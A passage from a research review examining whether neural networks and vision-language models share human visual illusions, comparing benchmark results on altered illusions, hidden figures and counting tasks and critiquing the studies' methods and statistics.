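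Untrained networks scored about 0.95 on the same figures. Strengthening an illusion means steadily changing the picture, for instance by enlarging the outer circles, and the activity of a network with random weights will often change steadily too. A high correlation is therefore almost no evidence of what training has taught a network. Only the direction of the change can provide that evidence, because in untrained networks it varied with the starting weights. But Ranka and Chopra had only one trained copy of each model, so they could not check whether training always produces the same direction, a check that Kirubeswaran and Storrs did make for the snakes. At one layer of the church model, though, the colour illusions shifted attention one way in the trained network and the other way in all three untrained copies, which is one encouraging sign that training matters.

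They also tested whether the signal depends on particular parts of the network. At the bottleneck, they switched off the 140 channels (sets of units that respond to the same feature) that distinguished most strongly between the two regions. The difference in activity at a later bottleneck layer fell by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for 500 random sets of 140 channels. This is good evidence that the signal has a specific source, but the 43.8% drop is inflated because they chose the channels using the same 35 pictures they tested on. When they chose channels on 34 pictures and tested the remaining one, the median drop was 21.8%. When they held out a fifth of the pictures at a time, it was 8.7%.

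Ranka and Chopra claim that the illusion never reaches the output. They took the internal activity produced by each illusion, inserted it into the processing of a version without the misleading surroundings, and measured the output pixels. The pixels did not measurably change in any of the four models they tested this way. Ranka and Chopra call these internal signals "perceptual phantoms" and warn that tests of a model's output may miss them.

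A check on the method, reported in an appendix, undermines this claim. The researchers inserted a deliberate brightness change into the target region's activity, and the pixels did not change then either, so the method cannot show that illusions in particular fail to reach the pixels. Another test gave mixed results. Switching off the 140 channels at the later bottleneck layer disturbed the output 9–14% less than switching off random channels, as the phantom idea predicts, but at the earlier layer it disturbed the output about 20% more.

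*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) measured each generator's prediction error, which avoids the problem of interpreting internal activity. If a generator has learned what pictures are usually like, its error should rise when a picture becomes less natural. Fukiage tested this with the Thatcher effect, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright, but people barely notice the change when the whole face is inverted. The study covered 25 image and video generators and ratings from 143 people.

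On a standardised scale, the change made upright faces look 2.73 units less natural to people and inverted faces 1.09 units less natural. The generators' median increase in error was 2.24 for upright faces and 0.84 for inverted ones. Across individual pairs of pictures, the median correlation between a generator's error and the human ratings was 0.75, and the highest was 0.84. Many of the generators were trained on captioned pictures, but the effect also appeared in models trained only on photographs with category labels. Those models could not have learned about the Thatcher effect from text, and their correlation with the human ratings reached 0.58.

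Fukiage also flipped shadows and reflections in computer-drawn scenes. People and generators both reacted to a wrong shadow for a teapot, and neither reacted much to one for an object with less distinctive sides. But when a reflection was slightly the wrong colour, people objected strongly, while the generators' errors rose only a little.

### The McGurk effect

Human-like errors can also arise when a network combines sound with video. In the McGurk effect, a person who hears "ba" while watching lips form "ga" often reports "da", which is in neither the sound nor the video. Grasse and Tata (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, tested several networks that had learned speech from videos of people talking. They paired real words, such as the sound "bat" with lips saying "vet", for which the fused word is "vat". They classified each response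 by which of the three words the network's internal representation most resembled.

Networks trained with background noise gave more fused answers, and more answers that followed the lips, than networks trained on clean sound. The Bayesian account would predict this, since noise makes the sound less reliable. When Grasse and Tata raised the training noise step by step in one network, both kinds of answer became more common until the noise was 5 decibels louder than the speech. When the noise was 10 decibels louder, the network followed the sound every time. They do not know why, and the weighted-average formula does not predict it.

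All the networks fused sound and lips less often than the 14 human listeners and followed the lips more often. But people still chose the "fused" word 74.4% of the time when they heard the recordings with no video, so many of their fused answers may have come from the sound alone.

Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, found the opposite difference in AV-HuBERT, one of the networks that Grasse and Tata tested. The study used syllables from Spanish speakers and gave each of 44 people one clip.

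| Response to "ba" with the lips of "ga" | AV-HuBERT (25 clips) | People (44) |
|---|---|---|
| "da" (fused) | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| "ba" (the sound) | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| "ga" (the lips) | 0% | 13.6% |
| "pa" | 0% | 6.8% |

When the lips matched the sound, the network answered "ba" for 24 of 25 clips, so it does not simply favour "da". But the samples are too small to establish that it fuses more than people do, since the gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 12. The nearly identical rates for "ba", which Portillo López treats as a sign that the network has captured a human threshold, could easily be a coincidence.

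Portillo López also concludes that the network lacks the variability of human perception. But the study compares one network with 44 people, so it mixes differences between people with randomness within each person. A fairer test would use many separately trained networks, whose results might vary as much as those of the retrained copies of PredNet.

### From these networks to vision-language models

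These experiments show that a network can make some human-like errors without any text to copy them from, so a VLM that makes the same errors may not be recalling them. But the experiments are far from showing that a VLM's errors come from its vision, partly because most VLM image encoders learn to match pictures with captions. That task is closer to classifying than to denoising, and Ranka and Chopra got their weakest results from classifiers.

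Fukiage also tested 12 image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned pictures. The encoders, too, reacted more to altered faces when the faces were upright. But the five best encoders had a median correlation with human ratings of 0.66, compared with 0.82 for the five best generators, even though Fukiage chose each encoder's best layer after seeing the results. Unlike people, the best encoders also reacted about equally to wrong shadows whatever the object's shape. So an encoder may pass on some human-like tendencies to the language model, but probably fewer than a generator would.

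The vision studies here mostly concern brightness, colour, motion and faces, while the Müller-Lyer illusion concerns length. A denoiser's errors with greys therefore do little to explain why a VLM misjudges the finned lines. Developers also usually release only one trained copy of a model, so a human-like illusion in a single VLM could be an accident of its starting weights.

Even a strong illusion in the encoder would not determine the VLM's answer, because the language model may rely on text about the figure in its training data. Researchers could test this by measuring the encoder's response to a series of gradually changing figures and checking whether the VLM's answers change at the same points. If they do, the error probably starts in the encoder. If the answers stay the same while the encoder's response changes, the VLM is more likely recalling that text.

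## Benchmarks that use fixed sets of illusion images

Most tests of illusions in vision-language models (VLMs) evaluate only the model's answers. Researchers collect a set of illusion pictures, write questions and an answer key, and report how often the model's answers match the key. Because every model gets the same pictures, the scores are easy to compare. What a score means depends on the key. In some benchmarks the key gives the answer a person would give, and in others it gives the answer based on measured properties of the picture, such as length or brightness.

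### The first test for human-like answers

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced GVIL, the first benchmark of this kind for VLMs, in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*. They took 16 "root" illusions from the research literature and websites, then edited them into 100 images, for example by recolouring the circles in a size illusion. Three of the five categories concern colour. The other two concern size and length, and include the Ebbinghaus, Ponzo and Müller-Lyer figures. Using four tasks and several wordings of each question, they made 1,600 test items from the 100 images, each of which uses a pair of pictures.

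| Task | What the model does | Second picture in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different | Says whether two objects match in colour or size | The same objects without the illusion |
| Choosing an object | Picks left or right for a description such as "the ball that looks blue" | The objects swapped |
| Describing an object | Picks one of two descriptions for a given object | The objects swapped |
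| Locating an object | Draws a box around, say, "the smaller orange ball" | The objects swapped |

In the first task, the two objects are identical in both pictures. A model that answers "same" without the illusion and "different" with it counts as human-like. One that answers "same" both times counts as having no illusion. If a model answers "different" without the illusion, it has failed the control image, and Zhang and colleagues mark the item as not applicable. In the other three tasks, swapping the objects reverses the human answer, and a model must match people on both pictures to count as human-like.

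Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models from four families, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On the same-or-different task, an average of 15.6% of answers were human-like and 35.4% showed no illusion. The remaining 49% were unusable, mostly because the models could not recognize when two objects were identical. The table below gives the human-like share of the usable answers, calculated from the study's counts.

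| Family | Human-like share of usable answers, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| OFA | 9%, 35%, 44%, 31% |
| Unified-IO | 13%, 35%, 53%, 81% |
| InstructBLIP | 29%, 47% |
| LLaVA | 6%, 3% |

The study's best-known finding is that larger models gave more human-like answers. In both families with enough versions to test, the correlation with size was positive across all four tasks. But each correlation rests on only four models, and just three of the eight were statistically significant. LLaVA showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up more of the patterns in human data, which would be consistent with models recalling human answers as well as with their processing images as humans do. All of these models have long been superseded, so this first result is not a guide to current models.

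The paired test gives no credit to a model that always answers "different", but a model that always answers "same" looks immune to illusions. LLaVA's larger version gave 195 no-illusion answers and 6 human-like ones, roughly what always answering "same" would produce. On the choosing and describing tasks, the best human-like rates were 14.0% and 11.2%. Random guessing between two options would match people on both pictures 25% of the time, so these models were probably repeating one answer whichever way round the objects were.

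The locating task gave better evidence. The largest Unified-IO model matched people on 44.5% of items. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention the OFA models gave each of the two objects when processing the description. Without the inducers, the split was nearly even. With them, attention shifted towards the object a person would choose, and the shift grew with model size. So the inducers influenced these models in the human direction, though less than a real difference in size between the objects did. Only the research team checked that the pictures fool people, so "human-like" here means matching the answers the team expected.

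### Scores for physical accuracy

Later benchmarks mostly score answers against the physical facts. *HallusionBench* has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, but only 144 concern illusions. The rest cover charts, maps, tables, videos, mathematics and other material. Half of the illusion questions use edited figures, for which the usual answer may be wrong.

Its main measure, question-pair accuracy, gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V scored 31.42%, compared with 15.60% for random answers. It scored 67.58% when each answer counted separately. The benchmark has no human baseline, and the rows labelled "Human" in its results show people's grading of the models' answers.

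By February 2026, HallusionBench scores were close together. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported 71.4 for its Qwen3.5-397B, 68.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 65.2 for GPT-5.2 and 64.1 for Claude 4.5 Opus. GPT-4V's score ranges from 31% to 80% depending on the measure, so comparing the newer scores with its 31.42% could overstate the improvement. The scores also cover the whole benchmark, so better chart reading alone could raise them. Larger models did not always score higher, since Qwen reported 70.0 for a model with 27 billion parameters and 67.6 for one with 122 billion.

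*IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024) is a test made entirely of illusions and hard-to-interpret scenes. The researchers collected more than 3,500 images from the web and removed any that GPT-4V could describe accurately, to limit the effect of memorised pictures. They wrote 435 multiple-choice test questions about the remaining 374 images. The wrong options often include the answer a fooled person would give. For example, one question asks how many cells are yellow in a grid of white cells, some of which look pale yellow, and the correct answer is zero.

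Three people answered every question, and their majority vote is the human baseline. The GPT-4V scores below come from a version of the test in which the model first received four solved examples.

| Category (questions) | People | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible objects (134) | 98.51% | 58.96% |
| Real scenes (64) | 98.44% | 54.69% |
| Hidden figures (45) | 100% | 46.67% |
| Angle (26) | 84.62% | 84.62% |
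| Size (46) | 63.04% | 69.57% |
| Colour (23) | 60.87% | 82.61% |
| All 12 categories (435) | 91.03% | 62.99% |

People scored much higher than GPT-4V overall but lower on size and colour, where classic illusions lead people to the wrong answer. GPT-4V's pattern of errors therefore differed from theirs. Its overall score looks low because Shahgir and colleagues chose pictures that GPT-4V had already failed to describe.

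A second task is to identify which, if any, of two side-by-side line drawings is an impossible object. People scored 100% and GPT-4V scored at most 49.7%, with chance at 25%. In the same format, GPT-4V scored 100% at identifying a particular brand of sports car in photographs. It could therefore follow the instructions and tell left from right, but had trouble with the geometry of the drawings.

The newest IllusionVQA scores that Shahgir and colleagues list are for 2024 models. The best was 71.72%, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models appear in newer benchmarks, which use different questions:

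- *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) covers illusions and visual anomalies. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.23% and OpenAI's o4-mini 55.19%, with chance at 29.13%.
- *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026) reports 61.39% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.22% for GPT-5.5 and 57.28% for Qwen3.5-397B.
- Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, used 904 misleading photographs of everyday scenes, such as a mug of milk that seems to be upside down. On open-ended questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 85.46%, Claude Opus 4.7 69.58% and GPT-5.5 50.50%.

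Gemini may lead on the everyday scenes partly because an earlier Gemini model drafted the questions and graded the open-ended answers. But Gemini 3.5 Flash also led by 13 points on true-or-false questions, which needed no grader. More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score by 5 to 9 points but slightly lowered Gemini's.

### Hidden figures that people see and models miss

Researchers have also made pictures where people usually give the right answer and models do not. *Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari et al., 2024) used an image generator to blend a digit, a piece of clothing, an animal or a string of characters into an unrelated scene. For example, the light and dark areas of a landscape might form a large rabbit. Some pictures contain no hidden figure, and the model has to answer that there is none.

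| Hidden figure | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.69% | 37.47% | 67.97% |
| Clothes | 74.60% | 16.67% | 48.73% |
| Animals | 93.03% | 34.89% | 83.99% |

The human scores come from three people per dataset, who judged a tenth of the pictures. GPT-4o identified every animal in the original pictures, so it could recognize the animals themselves. Blurring the pictures and converting them to grey raised nearly every model's score. BLIP-2, a much older model, rose from 32.64% to 93.73% on animals. Rostamkhani and colleagues describe this as outperforming humans, but the margin is under one point, and the people saw the pictures without blurring.

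*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) reported more extreme failures on HC-Bench, a set of 112 similar pictures. When asked directly about hidden content, 11 models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0 and 5.36%. None exceeded 11% even when the question included the answer, for instance by asking whether the picture contained a cat silhouette, although a model that agreed with every suggestion would have scored 100%. After the researchers shrank the pictures to 32–128 pixels, the same models scored between 91% and 100%.

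Shrinking and blurring help reveal the hidden figure because they average neighbouring pixels. The visible scene consists mostly of fine detail, such as leaves and bricks, while the figure is a broad pattern of lighter and darker areas. Suppose the figure makes an area 10 grey levels lighter, and the scene's texture varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 40. Averaging blocks of 8 by 8 pixels preserves the 10-level difference but, if the pixels vary independently, cuts the texture's standard deviation to 40/√64 = 5, half the size of the difference. The gain is smaller in practice because neighbouring pixels in real scenes resemble each other.

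Shrinking the picture also reduces the number of patches the hidden letter covers. In a large picture, the letter may stretch across hundreds of patches that each look like ordinary foliage or brickwork, and the model has to combine them to find it. After shrinking, a few patches cover the whole letter. Changing the brightness and contrast almost never helped, which fits this explanation, though Li and colleagues tried it on only one typical picture.

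They attribute the failure to redundancy. Large pictures produced about 1,000 nearly identical tokens and shrunken ones about 10. This is weak evidence that redundancy is the cause, because a smaller picture usually produces fewer tokens of every kind. Shrinking the pictures also doesn't always help. *Now You See the Hate* (2026), a study of hateful symbols hidden in pictures, tested a small Qwen model on HC-Bench. The model scored 17.0% on the original pictures, 2.7% on shrunken ones and 98.2% when it received several differently processed views.

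Training can fix much of the problem, although Li and colleagues call it an architectural flaw. Rostamkhani and colleagues gave the image encoder CLIP extra training on pictures with hidden animals, and its accuracy on new, unblurred pictures rose from 42.64% to 94.36%. This shows that the encoder could use the information in the pictures after training. The skill may be narrow, however, because the new pictures contained the same ten kinds of animal and came from the same generator.

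### Stripes and grids over ordinary photographs

Colour-mixing patterns produce a similar gap. In *Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models*, Basoc, Cosma and Radoi (2026) covered ordinary pictures with fine stripes or grids of colour. In one pattern, each small block becomes a mixture of black, white and a pure hue that adds up to the original colour. From far enough away, the eye merges the pieces and the original picture reappears. Researchers can apply the patterns to any picture at any strength, so the test doesn't depend on famous illusion figures.

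Nine open models identified animals almost perfectly in clean photographs, but their accuracy dropped to around 50% at the mildest distortions and kept falling as the patterns grew coarser. In a comparison at three distortion strengths, 61 students who saw each picture for three seconds did much better than the models. The models' errors also differed from human ones. A Gemma model incorrectly answered that one picture "clearly depicts a hippopotamus", and a Qwen model responded to some striped pictures with the title of a famous, brightly coloured Chinese painting. The Qwen response looks like a kind of recall triggered by the pattern.

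Larger language models did not reliably help. Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters performed almost identically. All three use the same image encoder, so the failure probably starts there. Basoc and colleagues found that averaged features from CLIP and similar encoders often barely changed as the distortion increased, while those from DINOv3, an encoder trained without captions, changed steadily. Shrinking the pictures eightfold and enlarging them again raised one Gemma model's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on some patterns, but hardly helped with a pattern of red, green and blue stripes, which simple averaging doesn't remove.

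People often step back or squint at such pictures without being told to. Basoc and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini a tool for running code, which it could have used to blur or shrink the pictures. Its accuracy did not improve, even when they required it to use the tool. They conclude that the model did not recognise when its perception was unreliable.

The results on hidden figures and colour patterns point to weak vision rather than inherited human illusions. The models receive plenty of fine detail but fail to combine it into a large shape. A shared prior should lead people and models to the same wrong answer, but here people are mostly right. Recall is also a poor explanation, because the pictures are new and there is no stock answer to repeat.

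### What a score leaves open

Famous illusions are likely to be in a model's training data. GVIL's root images came from published sources, many of HallusionBench's illusions came from GVIL, and GPT-4V could name every illusion in HallusionBench. Filtering, as in IllusionVQA, removes pictures that one model recognises, but another model may recognise some of those that remain. Recolouring a figure does little to prevent recall if the model has learned the general rule for that illusion. A model may also answer some questions correctly without the picture. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, GPT-4 Turbo received only the text of the questions and scored 39.61% overall. In one of the six categories it scored 87.95%, while GPT-4o, which had the pictures, scored 20.13%.

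A single score also mixes two kinds of correct answer. IllusionVQA counts what people see as correct for hidden-figure questions, but its colour questions often have answers that people get wrong because of the illusion. A model that answered exactly as the three human evaluators did would score 91.03% and still be fooled by more than a third of the size and colour illusions. Another model might get the same score by avoiding those illusions but missing hidden figures. A model that becomes more human-like scores higher on GVIL but may score lower on HallusionBench. Some newer datasets avoid this problem by asking about appearance and fact separately.

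A model can give the human answer to a standard illusion either because it recalls that answer or because it processes the image as people do. Better scoring or more standard illusions would not distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have to change the figures themselves.

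## Altered illusions: does the answer change when the picture does?

The most direct test for recall is to redraw a famous figure so that the usual answer is wrong, and to add a control image to check whether the model can detect the difference.

### Look-alikes with no illusion in them

Ullman took ten well-known illusions, including the Müller-Lyer arrows, the checker shadow and a drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, and made a look-alike of each in which things are as they seem. The arrows have shafts of very different lengths, the duck is an ordinary duck, and the grid in which people usually see imaginary grey blobs has real ones. Ullman calls these pictures "illusion-illusions", because a model that treats one as an illusion has mistaken an ordinary picture for an illusion. Nine of the ten illusions also had a simple control, such as a single plain triangle with the question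 "How many triangles are in this image?"

For the look-alikes and controls, an answer counted as human-like only if it was correct. Ullman assumed that people would get all of these right and did not test anyone. Of the eight models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini gave the most human-like answers to the real illusions, but they also reported most of the look-alikes as illusions. The other five models did about equally badly on all three kinds of image.

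Ullman then added the phrase "In the following visual illusion" to each question. With this wording, the three leading models reported all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions and also did much worse on the controls. This fits the recall explanation, since the phrase would prompt a model to retrieve what it has learned about illusions. But the phrase is false when the picture is a look-alike, so the models may have just followed the prompt. The results for the original wording are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

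Even with the original wording, the three leading models called some of the controls illusions. Ullman included the controls to check that models could answer the basic questions, so these failures leave some doubt about what the models could see. But weak vision alone would not explain the failures, because a model that can't tell whether a line is straight might guess wrong but would have no reason to mention an illusion. Ullman concludes that the models were probably matching pictures to similar ones in their training data. The experiment shows that the problem exists, but it used only ten illusions and one look-alike of each, too few to measure how common the problem is.

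### Extra legs and extra stripes

VLMBias, the benchmark in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, covers illusions and other familiar things with a well-known number of parts. In its altered images, animals have an extra leg, shoe logos have the wrong number of stripes and chessboards are missing pieces. The paper tests five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

All five models were first tested on 66 unaltered pictures, and they identified every subject and gave every count correctly. For the illusions, they could name each figure and state both the question that usually goes with it and the correct answer, so they had the information to answer from memory.

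| Subject | Change | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Logos | A different number of stripes, circles or points | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Invented grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Illusions | Half the figures altered to reverse the answer | 50.87% |

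The average across the seven tasks is 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted. Without the illusion task, which has yes/no questions and includes unaltered figures, the average drops to about 11.4%.

The models gave the well-known answer 78.02% of the time and got only 23.74% of the altered figures right. Their overall score on illusions, 50.87%, doesn't show this failure, because any model that never changes its answer gets about 50% on a set with equal numbers of original and altered figures. A model that guessed would also score about 50%, but it would be right about equally often on both kinds of figure.

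The researchers cut the animals and logos out of their backgrounds, and redrew the flags, boards and other abstract pictures to look less familiar. Mean accuracy then rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of predicted wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. So when the models stopped giving the usual answer, they gave the right one only about half the time. Recall explains many of the original errors, but the models' vision also seems somewhat weak, because a model whose only problem was recall should have counted correctly once it stopped recalling.

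The invented grids also complicate the recall explanation. Each grid has cells of dots or tally marks, with more marks towards the centre, and one cell that breaks the pattern. The researchers made up these grids, so no one had written about them, yet 43.45% of answers gave the number that would fit the surrounding pattern. The models must have formed this expectation from the picture. This is closer to a prior than to recall, and it is what the Bayesian formula would predict for a model with unclear visual information about the cell. Likewise, if a model can't distinguish four legs from five on a dog, four is more likely to be correct.

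Asking the models to double-check their answers or showing them examples of five-legged pumas barely helped. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some questions, but beyond a certain length accuracy fell again. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, it used them on only 29.66% of questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 did about as badly as the original five models. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so at least some of the pictures are hard to judge quickly.

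### Newer models and easier counts

All those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary subject and an altered copy, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They kept most counts small because models count large numbers of things badly even when no expectation misleads them.

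| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Two open models scored highest on altered pictures, Gemma-4-31B at 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B at 62.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures but did worse than the average model on altered ones. A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model is counting. The human scores come from a majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes, but the gap between people and models is far too large for that to explain.

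Each question had four options, so a model choosing at random among the three wrong ones would give the usual number in about a third of its errors. The models gave it in 77% of theirs, and they also gave it when they had to supply the number themselves. This rules out random guessing as the main cause of the errors.

Missing parts misled the models more often than extra parts did. Models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the altered picture had fewer parts than usual, compared with 22–36% when it had more. A missing leg leaves only a gap, with no added feature like an extra tail for a model to detect.

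Alzahrani and colleagues also looked for what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must get the expectation from recognizing the subject in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts. Even with the warning, accuracy averaged only 53.8%. They ran the main test with extended reasoning off, which might understate what newer models can do, but turning it on in four open models added only 3.8 points.

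People make almost none of these mistakes, so models cannot have inherited them as they might inherit an illusion. Instead, models have learned from human pictures and text that rabbits have two ears, and they rely on this knowledge when they should count.

### Twenty-seven illusions with matched controls

Counting ears is different from comparing lengths, and the inducers in an illusion figure could affect the comparison directly. Sun and colleagues therefore built VI-Probe, a benchmark that applies the same idea to 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. For each original figure, they made altered versions with a different answer, such as Müller-Lyer figures with unequal lines. They then removed the inducers from both kinds of figure to make matched controls.

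Sun and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, all since superseded. They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether two lines are the same length and whether they are different lengths. A model scored only if it answered both correctly, so a model that says yes to everything gets no credit. But a model that consistently judges every pair to be the same can still score 100% on most of the originals and 0% on their altered versions.

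To compare the effect of alteration with and without inducers, they defined an illusion multiplier, R:

R = |A(original) − A(altered)| / (|A(original control) − A(altered control)| + 0.001)

Each A is an accuracy between 0 and 1, and the small constant prevents division by zero. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on original illusions and 4.45% on altered ones, a drop of 87.27 points. On the controls, its accuracy fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, a drop of 44.31 points. Dividing the first drop by the second gives R = 1.97, so the alterations reduced GPT-5's accuracy almost twice as much when the inducers were present.

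| Model | Original | Altered | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.17% | 17.83% | 83.79% | 20.69% | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 46.21% | 47.41% | 55.86% | 66.14% | 0.12 |

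Sun and colleagues interpret a value well above 1 as memory overriding vision, as in GPT-5; a value near 1 as competition between the two, as in Claude Opus 4.1; and a value below 1 as a sign of weak vision, as in the Qwen models.

The recall explanation is convincing for GPT-5. A model fooled the way people are would label the equal lines in the original figures as different, and GPT-5 almost never did. Weak vision is part of the problem, since GPT-5 missed nearly half of the differences between targets shown without inducers, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell from 52.24% to 4.45% when the inducers were added.

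An additional test supports this reading. Sun and colleagues showed models only the inducers, such as the Müller-Lyer fins without the lines or the Ebbinghaus rings without the central circles, and asked the usual questions about whether the lines or circles were the same size. GPT-5 always said they were. The Ebbinghaus result is stronger evidence, because the fins still mark out two equal gaps, while the rings leave no central circles to compare. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the usual answer to 64% of these Müller-Lyer pictures and none of these Ebbinghaus pictures.

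### Problems with the illusion multiplier

R is less useful for the other models because a value near 1 can occur without any competition between memory and vision. A model with no memory of illusions that answers "same" whenever it can't detect a difference would have an R of about 1, since it would do well on the originals and equally badly on the altered figures and the altered controls.

Low values have several possible causes too. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low R because it did so badly on the original illusions that it had little accuracy left to lose. Sun and colleagues attribute this to weak vision, but in their wider test the model gave the same answer to a question and its opposite 46.82% of the time, for instance by answering "no" to both. It may be failing to understand the questions, so its score is weak evidence about its vision. GPT-5 Nano has almost the same R, but it did about equally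 well on original and altered figures.

Averaging over 27 illusions also hides large differences between them. On the Müller-Lyer figure, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 100% on originals and 3% on altered versions, against 100% and 88% on the controls. That gives an R of about 8, compared with about 2.2 for GPT-5, so Opus is the clearer case of recall for this illusion. Opus also saw the difference between plain lines far more often than GPT-5 did, which makes its R larger because R is divided by the drop on the controls. Qwen3-VL-235B identified 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer figures correctly but none of the altered Ebbinghaus figures, so a single label for each model family is too simple.

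The models that did badly on the original illusions are the most interesting cases for inherited illusions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged size illusions with equal targets correctly only 26.45% of the time, but 90.91% of the time once the inducers were removed. GPT-4o Mini, an older model, went from 19.83% to 94.21%. Sun and colleagues take such results as evidence that these models rely on the picture because they have weaker memories of the illusions. But an observer fooled by the inducers would also judge equal targets to be equal in a plain picture and different in an illusion.

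The questions can't settle whether Haiku shares human processing because none requires it to say which target is larger. If Haiku judged the circle among small circles to be larger, as people do, that would support shared processing. If it chose at random, it might have been responding to the obvious difference between the surrounding rings.

### What counts as a stronger change

Sun and colleagues altered each figure by ten different amounts and plotted accuracy against the strength of the change. They report that GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5% at every strength, while Claude Opus 4.1's varied. They conclude that GPT-5 doesn't use the picture at all, while Opus combines the picture with memory.

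Something is wrong with these curves, however. A larger difference between two plain lines should be easier to detect, yet GPT-5's accuracy on altered controls fell from 70% to 25% as the strength increased. The paper describes strength only as a graded level, α, and gives no units. In the released dataset, *VI Probe* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strengths for the Müller-Lyer figure run from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5. The gap at 1.0 suggests that strength is the ratio of the altered length to the original, with 1.0 meaning no change.

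If so, the changes at 0.5 and 1.5 would both be large and those at 0.9 and 1.1 both small, so the scale does not run from weak to strong. Accuracy on the controls should then be lowest in the middle of the range. The paper also refers to strengths of ±0.5 and ±1.0, which do not match the values in the dataset. Until someone clarifies the scale, the shape of the curves is poor evidence about how any model works, and so is the point that Sun and colleagues mark on them as the strength at which people reliably notice a change.

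The main result for GPT-5 holds despite this problem. Its accuracy on size illusions was 1.98% over all ten strengths. Each strength has the same number of pictures, so even if every correct answer came from a single strength, accuracy there would be only about 20%. If the numbers are ratios, the set includes Müller-Lyer lines that differ by a factor of one and a half or two. People sometimes miss a difference of a few per cent when fins are present, but not one that large.

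### Does an instruction to ignore prior knowledge help?

Sun and colleagues also told the models to set aside what they knew and judge only from the image. On the altered size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 1.98% to 65.95%. They take this as proof that the model could see the differences all along and that the instruction stopped it from relying on memory.

But GPT-5's accuracy on the original size illusions fell from 98.35% to 14.05%. If the model had begun to see better, it would have got the altered figures right without failing on the originals. Its improvement on the altered figures and decline on the originals are what we would expect if it had only become more likely to answer "different". Averaging the two accuracies helps separate these possibilities, because a simple switch from "same" to "different" leaves the average at about 50%. The table gives these averages for size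 figures, calculated from Sun and colleagues' results.

| Model | Illusions, before | Illusions, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2% | 40.0% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.0% | 50.9% | 65.9% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.2% | 52.6% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.3% | 55.0% | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2% | 44.1% | 57.8% | 77.9% |

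On the illusions, the instruction mostly changed which answer the models tended to give, and GPT-5 became less accurate overall. On the controls, which showed the targets without inducers, two models improved. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B detected 55.70% of the differences between targets, up from 15.62%, and still identified every equal pair. The instruction can therefore improve a model's comparisons, but that benefit largely disappeared when the inducers were present.

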